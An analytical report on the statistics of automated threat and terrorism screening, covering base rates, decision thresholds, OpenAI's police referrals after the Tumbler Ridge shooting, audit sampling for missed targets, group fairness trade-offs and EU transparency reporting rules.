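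Meta gave a rare overall estimate in January 2025, when it announced the higher thresholds described earlier. It had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it thought one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate covers all kinds of rule-breaking, mostly violations far more common than support for terrorism, so precision for terrorist content could be considerably lower. It could also be higher, since much terrorist propaganda consists of copies of known files.

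Wrongly removed posts often come from people who document violence. In 2017, YouTube's new software for detecting extremist videos removed footage and whole channels that recorded the war in Syria, including some run by groups collecting evidence of war crimes. YouTube restored many after complaints. Lists of banned terms can also block legitimate posts. During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Instagram hid posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem. A contractor had added the hashtag to a block list after finding a militant group with a similar name on a US sanctions list. A consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct described the mistake in 2022.

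Outsiders have no good way to find the errors that nobody complains about. A platform could measure its error rate for terrorism by having trained people judge a random sample of removals without seeing the software's verdict. EU law now requires platforms to report error rates for automated moderation, but people could learn little about a category as rare as terrorism from a single figure for all categories.

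### What defenders count as success

The programmes that released numbers compare as follows:

| Programme | Screened | Flagged | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS pilots | 12,000 refugee and 1,500 other applicants | Not published | Helpful in "a small number of cases" |
| USCIS tally, programme name withheld | 2,499 cases | 17, and 8 "maybe" | Not published |
| EU passenger records, 2018–2019 | Air passengers across the EU | Not given in the judgment | At most 1 person in 6 |
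| Austrian passenger records, 2019 | 7.6 million records | 37,000 to 50,000 hits | 51 matches |
| Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas | Pupils' school accounts | More than 1,200 incidents | About a third |

Supporters of these programmes rarely defend them by their precision. They point instead to leads, to individual cases and to deterrence.

A flag that proves nothing by itself can still be a useful lead. In the few cases where USCIS said social media had helped, it described the benefit as a post that led an officer to ask a better question in an interview. The value of such a lead depends on what the officer would have found by spending the same time on something else. USCIS's briefing suggests that targeted vetting was a better use of that time, but it doesn't directly compare the two.

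Individual cases are the most persuasive evidence, and the EU Court relied on them when it wrote that the system had already found passengers who presented a risk. For most parents, the dozens of emergencies that Lawrence's officials describe would, if accurate, outweigh many misread homework assignments. But someone has to check what would have happened without the software. A teacher or friend may already have noticed the same pupil, and the police may already have been looking for the same passenger. OpenAI's referrals to the police would need the same check.

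Deterrence is harder to test. Officers will find no terrorists if reading applicants' posts has deterred terrorists from applying for visas, but they will also find none if none would have applied anyway. The effect on everyone else is easier to measure. One study cited by the Brennan Center found that, after news of US government surveillance, internet searches in 41 countries for terms people thought might get them into trouble fell by about 4%. Nearly all the people making those searches were presumably harmless. A terrorist who knows that an officer will read his profile can delete his posts or open a new account before he applies, while a student with nothing to hide may leave up an old joke for the officer to find.

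## Do missed attackers justify flagging more people?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them children. The B.C. government (2026) counts another 27 wounded. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then opened fire at her former school, where she killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

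O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. Van Dort (2026) reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees looked at the posts.

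### The case for reporting more people

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its software flagged one who later committed mass murder. After the flag, people read her conversations and found them serious enough to ban her. The base-rate objection is strongest against a detector's raw output, but people had already reviewed this case.

The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had visited the home several times over the shooter's mental health and had taken her for assessment under the Mental Health Act, according to CTV News' *Here's what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter*. A police commander quoted in Q107's *Father of Tumbler Ridge school shooter issues statement* said officers had seized guns there about two years earlier and later returned them to their lawful owner.

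Suppose that, judging by her chats alone, she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, and that a police record like hers is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other banned users. Together, the chats and the record put the chance at about 2%. Neither OpenAI nor the police could have made that estimate alone. A company that waits until its own evidence is convincing will therefore withhold cases that the police could have recognised as dangerous.

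It also seems far worse for the company to fail to report a killer, which may lead to children's deaths, than to report a harmless person, who may get a visit from a police officer.

### How much worse a miss has to be

Decision theory turns that comparison into a rule. Let p be the probability that a flagged person will attack, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against an attacker. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

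p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an attacker and flagging an innocent person are equally bad, the threshold for flagging someone is a 50% chance that they are an attacker. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Criminal courts treat punishing an innocent person as the worse error. The English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91% for conviction.

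The 95% detector correctly flags 95 people and wrongly flags 49,995, so acting on all its flags is justified only if missing an attacker does more than about 526 times as much harm as a false accusation. Many people would accept 526 needless phone calls to prevent a murder, but far fewer would accept 526 wrongful arrests.

The rule so far assumes that acting always prevents the attack. If it does so only a fraction e of the time, the threshold becomes

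p > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

If acting stops one attack in ten, a miss has to cost more than 5,260 times as much as a false accusation.

The figure of 526 is also an average over all flags, but anyone proposing to flag more people has to justify the extra flags, which are less likely than average to be correct. The table shows what each loosening of the threshold adds for the bell-curve version of the detector, in a population of one million with 100 targets.

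| Change in false positive rate | Extra targets found | Extra innocent users flagged | Innocent users per extra target | Innocent users per target, all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 25 | 900 | 36 | 17 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 25 | 8,999 | 360 | 120 |
| 1% to 5% | 12 | 39,996 | 3,333 | 526 |

An operator who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false accusation should accept the second change and refuse the third. The same operator would wrongly accept both if they looked only at the average of 526.

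### A look, a ban or a police visit

The consequences of a false accusation depend on what the screener does with the flag. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security expert Schneier compares terrorism with credit card fraud. When a bank's software wrongly flags a card for fraud, an operator phones the cardholder to check a couple of purchases, and few customers mind if it happens rarely. A false accusation of terrorism can have far more serious consequences.

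The mildest response to a flag is for an employee to read the conversation. At ten minutes each, reading 527 flagged accounts to reach one real target takes about 88 hours. Even if reading prevented an attack for only one in every hundred targets, each prevented attack would take 8,800 hours, or about five people working for a year, which is little work if it stops a mass shooting. Whether the reading is worthwhile depends on the base rate, though. At Sageman's rate of 3 plotters per 100 million people, the same detector would produce about 1.75 million flags for each plotter it found, and reading them would take about 160 people a year.

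Reading flagged material also intrudes on people's privacy, which the staff hours don't measure. Geist (2026) points out in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to monitor chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, and so to almost everything people write.

A harmless user who is banned loses their account, though OpenAI lets people appeal. A ban does little to stop an attacker. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account, which the company's system for catching returning users missed, and OpenAI found it only after the police released her name. The ban also cut off conversations that might have shown her becoming more dangerous. A ban keeps the company's product from helping with an attack, but someone with access to guns can carry one out without a chatbot.

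A police visit has a better chance of preventing violence, but it can do much more harm to innocent people. The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that a ban stops 2% of real attackers, a police visit 20% and an arrest 50%. It compares acting on all of the detector's flags with acting only on those that remain after two independent checks, which leave 77 targets and 125 innocent people.

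| Action | Innocent people affected per attack prevented, raw flags | The same after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 26,300 | 81 |
| Police visit | 2,630 | 8 |
| Arrest | 1,050 | 3 |

Real checks would be less independent than the comparison assumes, but it shows why a screener can reasonably read thousands of accounts without being justified in reporting most of them.

Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack. Officers had already seen the attacker several times without lasting effect. They might also have found no plan in June, since US prosecutors, who have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025. But a report of violent conversations could have led police to watch her more closely or to object to guns in the house.

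### Whom OpenAI now reports

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. It can now report a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. The looser criteria should raise recall, since people who plan violence may never type out those details, but they should also lead to reports on more people who were only fantasising, writing fiction or venting.

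OpenAI described the criteria publicly in April 2026, but O'Leary had already set them out in the February letter and dated the work on them to "several months ago". The change may have come before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria existed before February, a review of recent bans might have turned up this account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the account if it found it today.

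Victims and the province dispute the company's version of events. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints that students, teachers and others who were at the school filed on 2 September, following a first group of suits in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to be a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

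Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played a part. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not address what the investigators recommended. On 21 September British Columbia announced its own suit, alleging that OpenAI failed to tell the police about threats made on its platform (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

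The two versions of events call for different remedies. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators thought the case met even the old standard, and the problem was who made the decision. A lower threshold would not help if executives could still overrule the people who read the conversations. If OpenAI is right, its threshold was too high to catch this case, and the difficult question is how many other accounts a lower one would flag.

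The only published result of the new criteria is OpenAI's statement that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the total. The company did say that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

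The total number of referrals is compatible with almost any level of performance. If 100 of 200 referred users were about to hurt someone, and OpenAI failed to refer five others who were, precision would be 50% and recall 95%. If only five of the 200 were about to hurt someone, and OpenAI missed 100 others, precision would be 2.5% and recall about 5%. OpenAI would have announced the same total in both cases. A rise next quarter could come from more violence, more users, looser criteria or more nervous reviewers.

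Two missing numbers would narrow this down. The first is how many accounts software flagged and staff read, which would show how selective the referrals were. The second is how many referred people had taken a step towards violence. Outcomes can be hard to interpret, though, because someone who did nothing after a police visit may have been harmless or may have changed their mind.

OpenAI supported its claim of disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One was about cyberstalking in Florida, which is a crime but not obviously a violent plot. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he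 is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, but that is a different kind of success from stopping a terrorist. Threats against relatives are much more common than terrorist plots, so a referral system that covers both could have respectable precision while finding hardly any would-be mass killers.

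### The accounts whose owners did nothing

After an attack, investigators look back through the attacker's messages and nearly always find something alarming. But many harmless people may write similar messages, just as Clemmow's survey showed that many have other warning signs. A reviewer in June 2025 needed to know how many harmless people did so.

Suppose that in a year OpenAI's reviewers see 20 accounts as worrying as this one, and that one of the 20 users will go on to kill. If a police visit stops one such attacker in five, reporting every such account means about 95 visits to harmless people for each attack prevented. Few people would call that too many. If the reviewers instead see 2,000 such accounts, still with one attacker among them, preventing one attack takes about 10,000 visits, and the choice is much harder. Whether the company's decision was reasonable at the time depends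 heavily on how many such accounts its reviewers see, and OpenAI has not published that number.

The public doesn't hear about the other users because they didn't attack anyone. Newspapers don't report, for example, that a man who described a shooting to a chatbot in June had hurt no one by February.

Hindsight also changes how people read the file, because a violent scenario looks like a plan once they know what the user did. When O'Leary gave the assurance that OpenAI would report the account today, the company already knew whose account it was. A fairer test would mix that user's conversations with those of other banned users and ask reviewers who did not recognise the case to choose which accounts to report.

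The same problem can make screening look worse than it is. If a referral leads the police to talk someone out of an attack, a review of past attacks will miss that success. The argument over Tumbler Ridge also leaves out attackers whom the software never flagged, and no change to the referral rules would have caught them.

### Can software find terrorists at all?

Some researchers think that no threshold can make this kind of screening worthwhile. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviews the literature and concludes that "algorithms don't work for detecting terrorism". Munk objects to the consequences of errors and the poor statistical quality of the predictions, and also argues that the systems reinforce their own mistakes. For example, if the police investigate only people the software flags, every terrorist they find comes from that group, and software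 trained on those cases will keep flagging the same kind of person.

The headline figure comes from a review, not from a test of a detector, and Munk presents it as a possible number, not a typical one. Other writers have reached very different totals. Wainer and Savage imagined 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people and a detector that was 99% accurate. The Wall Street Journal reported a blogger's estimate for software that scans private communications. A detector that catches nearly every terrorist and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce all of these figures at different base rates:

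| Estimate | False positives per terrorist | Matching base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wainer and Savage | About 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Blogger quoted in the Wall Street Journal | About 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Munk | Up to 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Sageman | About 333,000 | 3 in 100 million |

Wainer and Savage used these base rates themselves, as did Sageman, while the other two are worked back from the totals. So the disagreement may be mostly about how rare terrorists are. The detector's accuracy also matters. With a false positive rate of 1 in 20,000, the figure Faculty reported for its ISIS video tool, Munk's 100,000 would fall to 500. Nobody has shown that software can predict people's behaviour with anything like that accuracy, and there are few attackers to learn from. In 2020, Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci gave this shortage of data as a reason for policymakers to reconsider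 how likely such algorithms are to succeed.

Sageman counted wrongful arrests, so his calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that police should not arrest people for matching a profile, however good, or for expressing extreme views. Police could instead wait until somebody has taken a practical step towards an attack, which is the test he used when counting plots. They would then miss some attackers who prepare quickly or alone, but they could still make enquiries earlier.

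### Ranking cases and accusing people

Screening can also help analysts decide what to read first, which requires much less precision than accusing someone. *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2006) used the rarity of terrorists to argue against mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. One reader replied that three million false positives would be a problem, but that a system that produced 30,000 could be useful.

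At a false positive rate of 1%, for example, the bell-curve detector flags 10,082 of the million users, including 83 of the 100 targets. Reading those accounts would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work. If that person read 10,082 accounts chosen at random instead, they would expect to find about one target. The detector makes the analyst about 80 times as productive, even though more than 99% of the people it flags are harmless.

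So Munk's argument is strong against software that accuses people but weaker against software that prioritises what an analyst reads. OpenAI's process does both. Reviewers can dismiss a flag or give it low priority, in which case the user loses little more than some privacy. A referral gives the user's name to an organisation that can search their home or lock them up, so it is much closer to an accusation, even if the company means it only as a lead.

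Three things tend to make agencies treat a high ranking as an accusation. A ranked list always has a top, so an analyst told to pass on the ten highest cases will do so even in a week when all ten people are harmless. The officers who receive the cases may also misread the scores. A contributor to GNET writes that police are not normally trained to interpret them, which makes officers more likely to act on false positives. Finally, an agency may not be free to ignore weak leads. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the political scientist John Mueller recalls that the FBI used to sort its terrorism leads and drop the weakest, but that after September 2001 its director ordered agents to follow up every one. Under that rule, agents have to spend time even on a lead with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

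The extra work of flagging more people can itself cause misses. Moody made this objection in *Why Requiring Social Networks To Monitor Posts To Spot Terrorists* (2014), when the British government wanted social networks to look for terrorists among their users. He expected intelligence agencies to receive so many false leads that they could not pick out the real ones. Norwegian SciTech News quotes the researcher Sætnan, who argues that the authorities had enough data before the September 2001, Boston Marathon and Charlie Hebdo attacks but lacked the systems, expertise and capacity to use it. The Tumbler Ridge case partly fits that description, since police knew about the guns and the attacker's mental health. But they did not know about the chats, and a single well-described referral would hardly have overwhelmed them.

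Better evidence would help more than extra leads. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) proposes that AI companies and social media platforms routinely share warning signs. A user who asks a chatbot about past school shootings and posts pictures of guns on a forum for violent videos is more worrying than one who only asks the chatbot. But sharing could also spread mistakes. If a second platform bans someone because the first flagged them, the two decisions look like independent evidence even though the second is based on the first.

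### Who should set the threshold

The cost rule doesn't specify whose costs to count, and a company that decides alone is likely to consider its own. Before Tumbler Ridge, referring a user to the police risked a privacy scandal, while a missed attacker might never be traced back to the company. After more than thirty lawsuits, a miss can be extremely expensive, while a harmless user whom the police visit may never learn why they came. A company therefore used to have reason to refer fewer people than the public would want, and now has reason to refer more.

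Some people therefore want reporting rules set by law. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, and the B.C. government (2026) has asked Ottawa to set clear reporting thresholds for AI companies across Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

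Geist agrees that companies should not keep their standards secret, but he opposes a lower bar for reporting because harmless users could then face police investigations. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and he accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban alone. He wants companies to disclose their criteria for escalating a case and publish how many reports they make to the authorities each year. If the criteria turn out to be too strict, he wants uniform rules to follow.

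That order of events makes sense under the cost rule, since a legislature cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing roughly how many people fall on either side of it. OpenAI already publishes counts of its child sexual exploitation reports, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The company has promised a report on violence and other safety issues every six months from early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to particular figures.

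## What should be shown before a system is used on real people?

Before a system affects anybody, a screener can run it on real accounts without acting on its flags and measure much of what a legislature would need to know. The false positive rate is the easiest figure to measure, and recall is the hardest.

### How many clean cases are enough

A system that flags none of n randomly chosen harmless people could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons whose patients have never had a particular complication.

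Showing a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a false alarm, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single false alarm raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The number of test cases a screener needs depends on how rare the targets are and how often a flag should be right. The table assumes 80% recall and no false alarms in the test.

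| Base rate | Clean cases for 1 flag in 10 to be right | For half to be right | For 9 in 10 to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 420 | 3,700 | 34,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,200 | 37,000 | 340,000 |
| 3 in 100 million | 14 million | 125 million | 1.1 billion |

The last row uses Sageman's rate for jihadist plotters. Its final figure is larger than the whole Western population he was counting in.

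The test takes less work than you might expect from these numbers, because the developer can run the software on a random sample and read only the accounts it flags. Reviewers who cannot tell whether a flagged person is dangerous can count the flag as a mistake, which hardly changes the measured false positive rate when targets are rare. For example, the 95% detector flags 5.009% of all users, which is almost the same as its false positive rate of 5%.

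Reading flags also gives a quick check of precision. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen flags and finds no target, precision is probably below 1%. If the reviewer finds one target, the upper limit on precision is still only 1.6%. At ten minutes per account, the review takes 50 hours.

Each case has to be a separate person. Thirty thousand posts by 300 users count as only 300 cases, because someone whose way of writing sets off the software once will probably set it off again. A random sample may also contain very few reporters or researchers, so the developer should test these hard negatives separately.

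A record of no false alarms can be weak evidence that a system's first alarm is correct. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a baby, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 newborn in 250,000. Doctors had already tested 13,000 newborns without a positive result. If that record meant the test never gave false positives, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. But if the false positive rate were at its upper limit, 3 in 13,000, her chance of having it would be 1.7%.

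To get a single answer, Smith and colleagues started from a guess of 1 false alarm in 1,000 and updated it with the 13,000 clean tests. The estimate fell to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The answer depends on the starting guess. Greater confidence in the same guess would have put her chance below 1%, while a lower and less certain guess would have put it at about 11%. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy. Thirteen thousand clean tests are too few to give a reliable answer for a condition that affects one baby in 250,000. A developer of threat detection software with a perfect record on a few thousand users has a similar problem.

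### Looking for the targets that the system missed

To calculate recall, somebody has to count the targets the system missed, which means checking people it cleared. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter for toxic comments from ten keywords. It was right about nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. The researchers could measure this because people had already labelled every comment.

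Randomly auditing unflagged accounts is almost useless for finding missed targets when the threat is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor would find about one target per 10,000 accounts read, even if the system had caught almost none of them. Missed targets are rarer still if the system works. The 95% detector leaves five among about 950,000 unflagged accounts, or 1 in 190,000.

Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% requires labeling about 96,000 randomly chosen items. The same formula gives 960,000 items for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If each item is an account that takes ten minutes to label, that is more than 90 years of work for one person.

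Auditors can save effort by reading more of the accounts in which missed targets are likely. In stratified sampling, they sort the unflagged accounts into bands by score, read a random sample from each band, and scale up the results:

missed targets = sum over all bands of (accounts in the band × targets found ÷ accounts read)

Suppose a system has caught 80 of the 100 targets among a million users. Most of the 20 it missed scored just below the threshold. An auditor has time to read 10,000 accounts and divides them equally between two bands:

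| Band | Accounts | Missed targets | Accounts read | Expected finds | Each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 16 | 5,000 | 8 | 2 targets |
| All other unflagged accounts | 940,000 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 188 targets |

A random audit of the same size would find 0.2 targets on average. The stratified audit typically finds about eight, which scale up to an estimated 16 missed targets. The estimated recall is then 80/96, or 83%, close to the true 80%.

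The audit is weakest in the large band, which contains four targets. In about one audit in 50, the auditor finds one of them, which counts as 188 targets and lowers estimated recall to 28%. In the other 49, the auditor finds none, but by the 3/n rule the band could still contain about 560 missed targets, which would make recall about 12%. The auditor would have to check 141,000 accounts in the band to lower that limit to 20.

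In Wei and colleagues' simulation, where about 4% of the remaining comments were toxic, stratified sampling cut the number of labels needed by up to half. On six Reddit forums it saved between 15% and 42%. They recommend labeling a small pilot sample in each band to find where further reading is most useful. Even if the method halved the labels needed for a rarer target, a test that would otherwise need 960,000 labels would still need 480,000.

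Pinterest uses a related method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company gives items with many views and high risk scores a better chance of entering the sample, then corrects for those unequal chances. Using the risk scores made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as using views alone. In a simulation, relying much more heavily on the scores made the margin of error 2.9 times wider, because each find among the rarely sampled items then counts as many, just as one find in the large band above counts as 188. *Needle in a Haystack*, a 2020 paper on label-efficient evaluation, applies this kind of sampling to whole precision-recall curves.

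Pinterest can run daily audits because a language model does the labelling, but the model also produces false positives. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the model mislabels 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the items it flags are harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and with the same error rate, it would flag about ten harmless items for every real one, so people would have to check each flagged item. The company also measures the share of views that go to harmful items, which is useful for protecting an audience but not for finding attackers.

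All these audits depend on the auditor being able to recognise a missed target. That is a reasonable expectation for propaganda videos, but a future attacker who writes nothing alarming gets a low score from the software and is then cleared by the auditor. Auditing also has a drawback of its own, since it requires reading the messages of thousands of people whom nothing connects to violence.

A screener can instead find people whom the police identified without the system's help, and check whether the system would have flagged what they wrote beforehand. If it flags all of 30 such people, the 3/n rule gives about 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of people like them. The test is valid only if none of them were in the training data. These people may also be unrepresentative, because the police find some kinds of plotter more easily than others.

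Known misses also set an upper limit on recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proves this for posts that a platform removes only after users report them. If a screening system has correctly flagged 40 people as threats and the police learn of 10 other real threats whom it cleared, its recall is at most 40/50, or 80%. There may be many more misses, which would lower the figure. The limit holds however the 10 cases were found, as long as the 40 include everyone the system correctly flagged.

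### Who bears the mistakes

The false positive rate can be much higher for one group than for others, as in the COMPAS court data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and the system wrongly flags its members twice as often as everyone else. Its share of the false accusations is

(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 9.5%

If a system wrongly flags an average of 5% of a million users, about 4,760 of the 50,000 people wrongly flagged belong to the group. The average would also be 5% if the system wrongly flagged everyone at the same rate.

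A sample large enough to measure the false positive rate for a whole population can be far too small to measure it for a group within that population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 30,000 people will include about 1,500 of its members. If the system flags none of them, the developer can conclude only that the group's false positive rate is below 1 in 500. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people from the group itself, with none of them flagged.

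In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that the best hate speech detectors had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Some of the gap may reflect how common hate speech is in each language, and the figures don't measure how often harmless Arabic speakers are flagged compared with harmless French speakers. In Nigeria, an open-source detector built for the country scored 30.9%, while Google's Perspective scored 8.6%. This suggests a system developed for English in general can fail on local varieties, although the researchers' labelling guidelines were closer to the Nigerian detector's definition of hate.

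HateDay has no comparison by religion. Anyone screening for jihadist threats would need to know how often the system flags ordinary Muslims who write about their faith. The 66 journalists, imams and other Muslims in De Smedt and colleagues' data are too few to measure this rate. Even if the system had flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 4.5%.

Better data cannot remove every difference. Suppose a system has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% in two groups, but 1 person in 1,000 is a target in the first and 1 in 10,000 in the second. About 44% of the flags are right in the first group and 7% in the second. To make precision equal without changing recall, the system would have to wrongly flag people in the second group ten times less often. Harmless people in the first group would then be ten times as likely to face an accusation. The formula for precision, solved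 for the false positive rate, shows why:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags an innocent person. Chouldechova (2017) showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. If 20% of the people who score 0.2 are targets, 30% of those who score 0.3 are, and so on, then a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of non-targets and y that of targets. Then

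(1 − b)x + by = b

If x and y must be the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

For rare violence, there are good reasons to prefer equal false positive rates across groups over equal precision. A harmless person then faces the same risk of being wrongly flagged whichever group they belong to. Developers can also measure false positive rates from harmless people alone, whereas comparing precision requires a base rate for each group, which nobody knows reliably. Setting a separate threshold for each religion would be a poor way to equalize the rates, since the system would have to record people's religion. Training the software on more harmless posts from the groups it misreads seems a better first step.

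### When flags become training data

Munk warns that terrorism prediction reinforces its own mistakes. For example, suppose two groups contain 50 targets each, and the software catches 30 in the first and 15 in the second. If the police investigate only flagged people, two-thirds of the 45 targets they know of will come from the first group. After retraining on those cases, the software may well find even fewer people in the second group.

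Testing on the same cases would not reveal the problem. The software flagged all 45 known targets, so its recall would appear to be 100% when it is actually 45%.

Wrong accusations can also enter the training data. If reviewers uphold one in ten of the 95% detector's 50,090 flags without independent evidence, the next training set will contain about 5,000 people labelled as targets, of whom at most 95 are. The next version would then be trained mostly to recognise people the first version had wrongly flagged.

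Developers can limit this by accepting a flag as a training label only when evidence from outside the system confirms it. They also need to keep auditing accounts that the software did not flag. Pinterest uses scores from its enforcement models to choose which items to examine but never as labels. Agarwal and colleagues add that a second opinion may not help if the software, the people who decide appeals and the auditors all apply the same mistaken interpretation of a policy. Measured precision would then be too high and fewer appeals would succeed, so both measures would make the system look more accurate than it is.

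### What EU law makes platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. Wei and colleagues objected that a platform could satisfy this rule with a flattering accuracy figure, and argued for reporting precision and recall. A 2024 European Commission regulation now requires all three, along with an explanation of how the platform calculated them.

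The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. If a platform calculated accuracy A, precision p and recall r on the same data, they also reveal what share of those data broke the rules:

b = (1 − A) / (1 + r/p − 2r)

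The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |

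YouTube's recall is much lower than TikTok's, but the two figures probably come from very different tests. TikTok's numbers are consistent with a test set in which nearly every post broke the rules, which can show very little about how the system treats harmless posts. YouTube's are consistent with something closer to ordinary use, where a program that removed nothing would also be about 98.9% accurate. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same data. Platforms may have averaged results across several systems, so the shares of rule-breaking posts implied by their figures are rough.

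Reporting by language was little better. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X reported them for seven and Pinterest for none.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two further gaps. The rules do not define an error, so a platform could measure accuracy as the share of removals that it did not reverse on appeal, then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. Platforms also do not have to declare a target in advance. If they did, outsiders could sometimes show that a platform had missed it. For example, a platform that promised to be wrong in at most 3% of removals, and then reversed 47,000 out of a million, would have broken its promise even if most wronged users never appealed. A low number of reversals, however, would not show that the platform makes few mistakes.

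### Limits on predicting crime, and rights to object

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess somebody's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. A tool that scores users by how closely their writing resembles that of past attackers looks much closer to the ban than one that finds explicit threats. Adding a reviewer who sees only the profile would not obviously make the scoring tool lawful, because "solely" concerns the evidence behind the prediction. The Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so it may not apply to the intelligence agencies most interested in finding terrorists.

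The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist material after an official order. It does not require them to use automated tools, but platforms that use them must have safeguards, including human oversight, against removing other material. The regulation protects posts that serve journalism, education, art or research, which detectors are most likely to misclassify as propaganda.

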